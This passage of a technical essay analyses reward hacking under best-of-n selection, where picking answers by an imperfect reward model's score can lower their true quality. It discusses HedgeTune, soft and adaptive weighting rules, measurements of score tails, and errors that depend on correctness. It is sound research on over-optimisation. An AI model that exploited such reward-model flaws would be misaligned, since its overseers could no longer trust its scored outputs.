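This is bounded and never negative. Since the average of uᵏ for the best of n answers is n/(n + k), the expected true reward of the winner is

n/(n + 1) − 2n/(n + 2) + 1.15n/(n + 3).

This rises from 0.1208 at n = 1 to 0.1267 at n = 2, falls to 0.1235 at n = 5, then rises again to 0.1270 at n = 10 and approaches 0.15 as n grows.

The gap is in how the proof uses a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often the average of a fixed function changes sign as the distribution it is averaged over varies within a family. The proof applies the theorem to the true reward multiplied by a term that depends on n, so the function isn't fixed.

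The conclusion does hold if r itself turns at most once. Integrating by parts, the slope of the winner's expected reward as n changes is

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du.

Suppose r rises up to percentile a and then falls. Dividing the slope by aⁿ doesn't change its sign, but it replaces uⁿ with (u/a)ⁿ. As n increases, this factor shrinks for u < a, where r′ is positive, and grows for u > a, where r′ is negative. The slope can therefore change from positive to negative, but not back. The same argument works with the signs reversed if r falls first and then rises.

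The function r is the expected-value curve m(x), with scores replaced by percentiles. Under contaminated normal noise that curve turns more than once, so the condition fails. This can happen even when true value is bounded. For firms whose skill was 0 or 1, contaminated luck made the curve rise, fall and rise again, and the expected skill of the best of n firms follows the same pattern as n grows. The theorem's conclusion therefore fails, although the second rise comes at such extreme n that most users could ignore it.

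*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing how hard to select. It needs a calibration set of answers with both a reward-model score and a true score, such as a judgement by a more expensive model. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and finds the n where the slope f′(n) is zero. If the curve turns more than once, that n could be at a minor peak or a low point. In the example above, the slope is zero near n = 2, but every n from 10 up does better. A user can avoid this by calculating expected true reward from the calibration data over the whole range of n and choosing the n where it is highest.

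The method also works for two softer selection rules. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a smaller λ gives the score less influence. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, which allows finer adjustments than changing n by whole numbers.

In one experiment, the scores were accurate except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The errors were placed among the top scores by design, so the experiment doesn't show that real errors follow this pattern.

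A more realistic experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, as in Gao and colleagues' work. It covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, and tuning found the peak. In others, true reward fell from the start as the score rose, and the best choice was not to select at all. Contamination that is independent of true value can't produce this immediate decline, because selecting on the score would still help a little at first.

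### Measuring the tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested whether real reward models have the heavy-tailed errors that its theorem about vanishing gains requires, partly by searching for strings of text with extremely high scores. The results were consistent with light tails, but according to the paper, future sources of reward might have heavy tails.

In a newer check, Yano and colleagues fitted several families of distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers and counted how often each family passed a test of fit. The table shows their results for incorrect answers, which matter most for a decline.

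| Reward model | Normal | Student's t | Skewed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 45% | 48% | 67% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 4 billion | 20% | 21% | 55% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 9% | 9% | 41% |

Allowing heavier tails, as Student's t does, hardly improves the fit, which agrees with the earlier finding of light tails. Allowing skew improves it a lot, so the normal distribution assumed by the formula for n* describes many problems poorly.

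On GSM8K, most of the reward models gave incorrect answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Part of the larger variance in incorrect answers' scores therefore came from answers that scored too low to be selected. A larger variance shows that errors depend on correctness, but it doesn't prove that incorrect answers dominate among the highest scores.

Light tails don't rule out contamination, because the contaminated normal is itself light-tailed. If one answer in 10,000 is badly mis-scored, a test of fit on a few thousand scores will usually miss it. *Catastrophic Goodhart*'s measurements make it less likely that the gain disappears entirely as n grows without limit, but they provide little evidence about whether it falls temporarily at the values of n people use.

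Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose how hard to select for each question based on the shape of the top scores. They scale the scores between 0 and 1 and assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). A large κ means that many scores are close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail. The term usually means that some scores can be far from the rest, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

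When κ is small, high scores are rare and Hsu and colleagues' analysis favours aggressive selection to find them. When κ is large, it favours caution, because strong selection then adds more distortion than it gains. They estimate κ from the top √N of the N scores and use it to set a parameter α between 1 and 2. They then choose an answer at random, with weights proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

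As α approaches 1, the weighting becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 the weights increase linearly with the score. For example, with λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weighting, but only 1.8 times as likely at α = 2. At α = 1.5 the ratio is 2.9, so going halfway from α = 1 to α = 2 already provides most of the added caution about high scores.

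Hsu and colleagues tested this on school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice questions, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Linear weighting avoided the decline but soon stopped improving. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than linear weighting and also avoided the decline. It did the same on a test of human preferences where another reward model supplied the true scores.

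The improvement is useful, but κ measures only where the scores are, not which are wrong. Many answers scoring near the maximum might be excellent or might share a flaw that the reward model scores highly. Yano and colleagues similarly note that best-of-n can keep improving even when scores have a heavy tail, provided that correct answers dominate the tail. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and unreliable when the scores form several clusters. Contamination can create such clusters, so the estimate may fail in some of the cases where caution matters most.

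### Errors that depend on true value

In the standard example, a bad trial is equally likely to overstate the value of a good intervention or a poor one. There is little reason to expect this symmetry with reward models. For instance, a reward model that scores confident writing more highly may overrate wrong answers more than right ones, because right answers have less room to be overrated. The expected-value curve can then fall below the prior mean, as in the RAMO example, where accuracy is 48% with 256 answers and 50% with a single answer.

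This is a serious objection to treating reward-model errors as independent noise. The derivations still hold for independent noise, but their conclusion that strict selection never does worse than no selection doesn't carry over to reward models.

Dependence can't explain every rise and fall by itself, however. Suppose that true value and error are jointly normal and have a covariance of C. The expected-value curve is still a straight line, with slope

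(τ² + C)/(τ² + σ² + 2C).

The slope is negative if C is below −τ². With τ = 1, σ = 2 and a correlation of −0.6, for example, C is −1.2 and each extra point of score lowers expected true value by 0.08. Expected true value then falls in a straight line as the score increases, so selection does harm from the start. It can rise and then fall only if the relationship between error and true value changes as the score increases. In Yano and colleagues' model, it changes because the scores of incorrect answers have a wider spread.

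Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*, study the gap between a measure and its goal without assuming that the gap is independent of the goal. When both are light-tailed, they find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. When only the gap is heavy-tailed, they construct an example in which the speed of over-optimisation depends on how heavy the tail is. The light-tailed result can't extend to every kind of dependence. In the RAMO example, both tails are light, but accuracy falls to zero because the normally distributed errors have different spreads for correct and incorrect answers. If all errors came from either one of those distributions, independently of correctness, accuracy would rise to 100%.

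### Separating rare errors from steady ones

The most direct test compares a large n with n = 1 on questions chosen in advance. If the selected answers are worse than unselected ones, errors must depend on true value. Choosing questions because selection failed on them would bias the test, since some of those failures would be due to chance.

If true reward falls but stays above its starting level, the spread of true values among answers with the same score can help identify the cause. When true value is normal and the noise is independent, the expected-value curve falls only at scores where this spread is wider than among all answers, as it is near a score of 5 in the standard example. If the reward model instead systematically favours worse answers, those with the same high score may all be similarly mediocre. A falling average with a narrow spread would therefore be evidence against rare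 independent errors as the cause, at least where true reward is roughly normal. This test is unsuitable when true reward is measured only as right or wrong, because the average then determines the variance.

A second reward model trained on different data can also help. When the two models' mistakes are rare and unrelated, the second will give ordinary scores to most of the answers that the first scored too highly, just as an independent retest eliminates most botched trials. If both models give confident or long answers inflated scores, selecting on their combined score will still lead to a decline in true value. Agreement between the models can't show that the top answers are good, because both may make the same rare mistakes.

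The measured spreads are the clearest evidence so far against fully independent errors, and Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that true reward declines well before rare errors would matter. Neither rules out rare large errors on individual questions. To measure those, researchers would need to draw new answers for each question, score them with the reward model, and check the true value of many of the highest-scoring answers, not only the top one.
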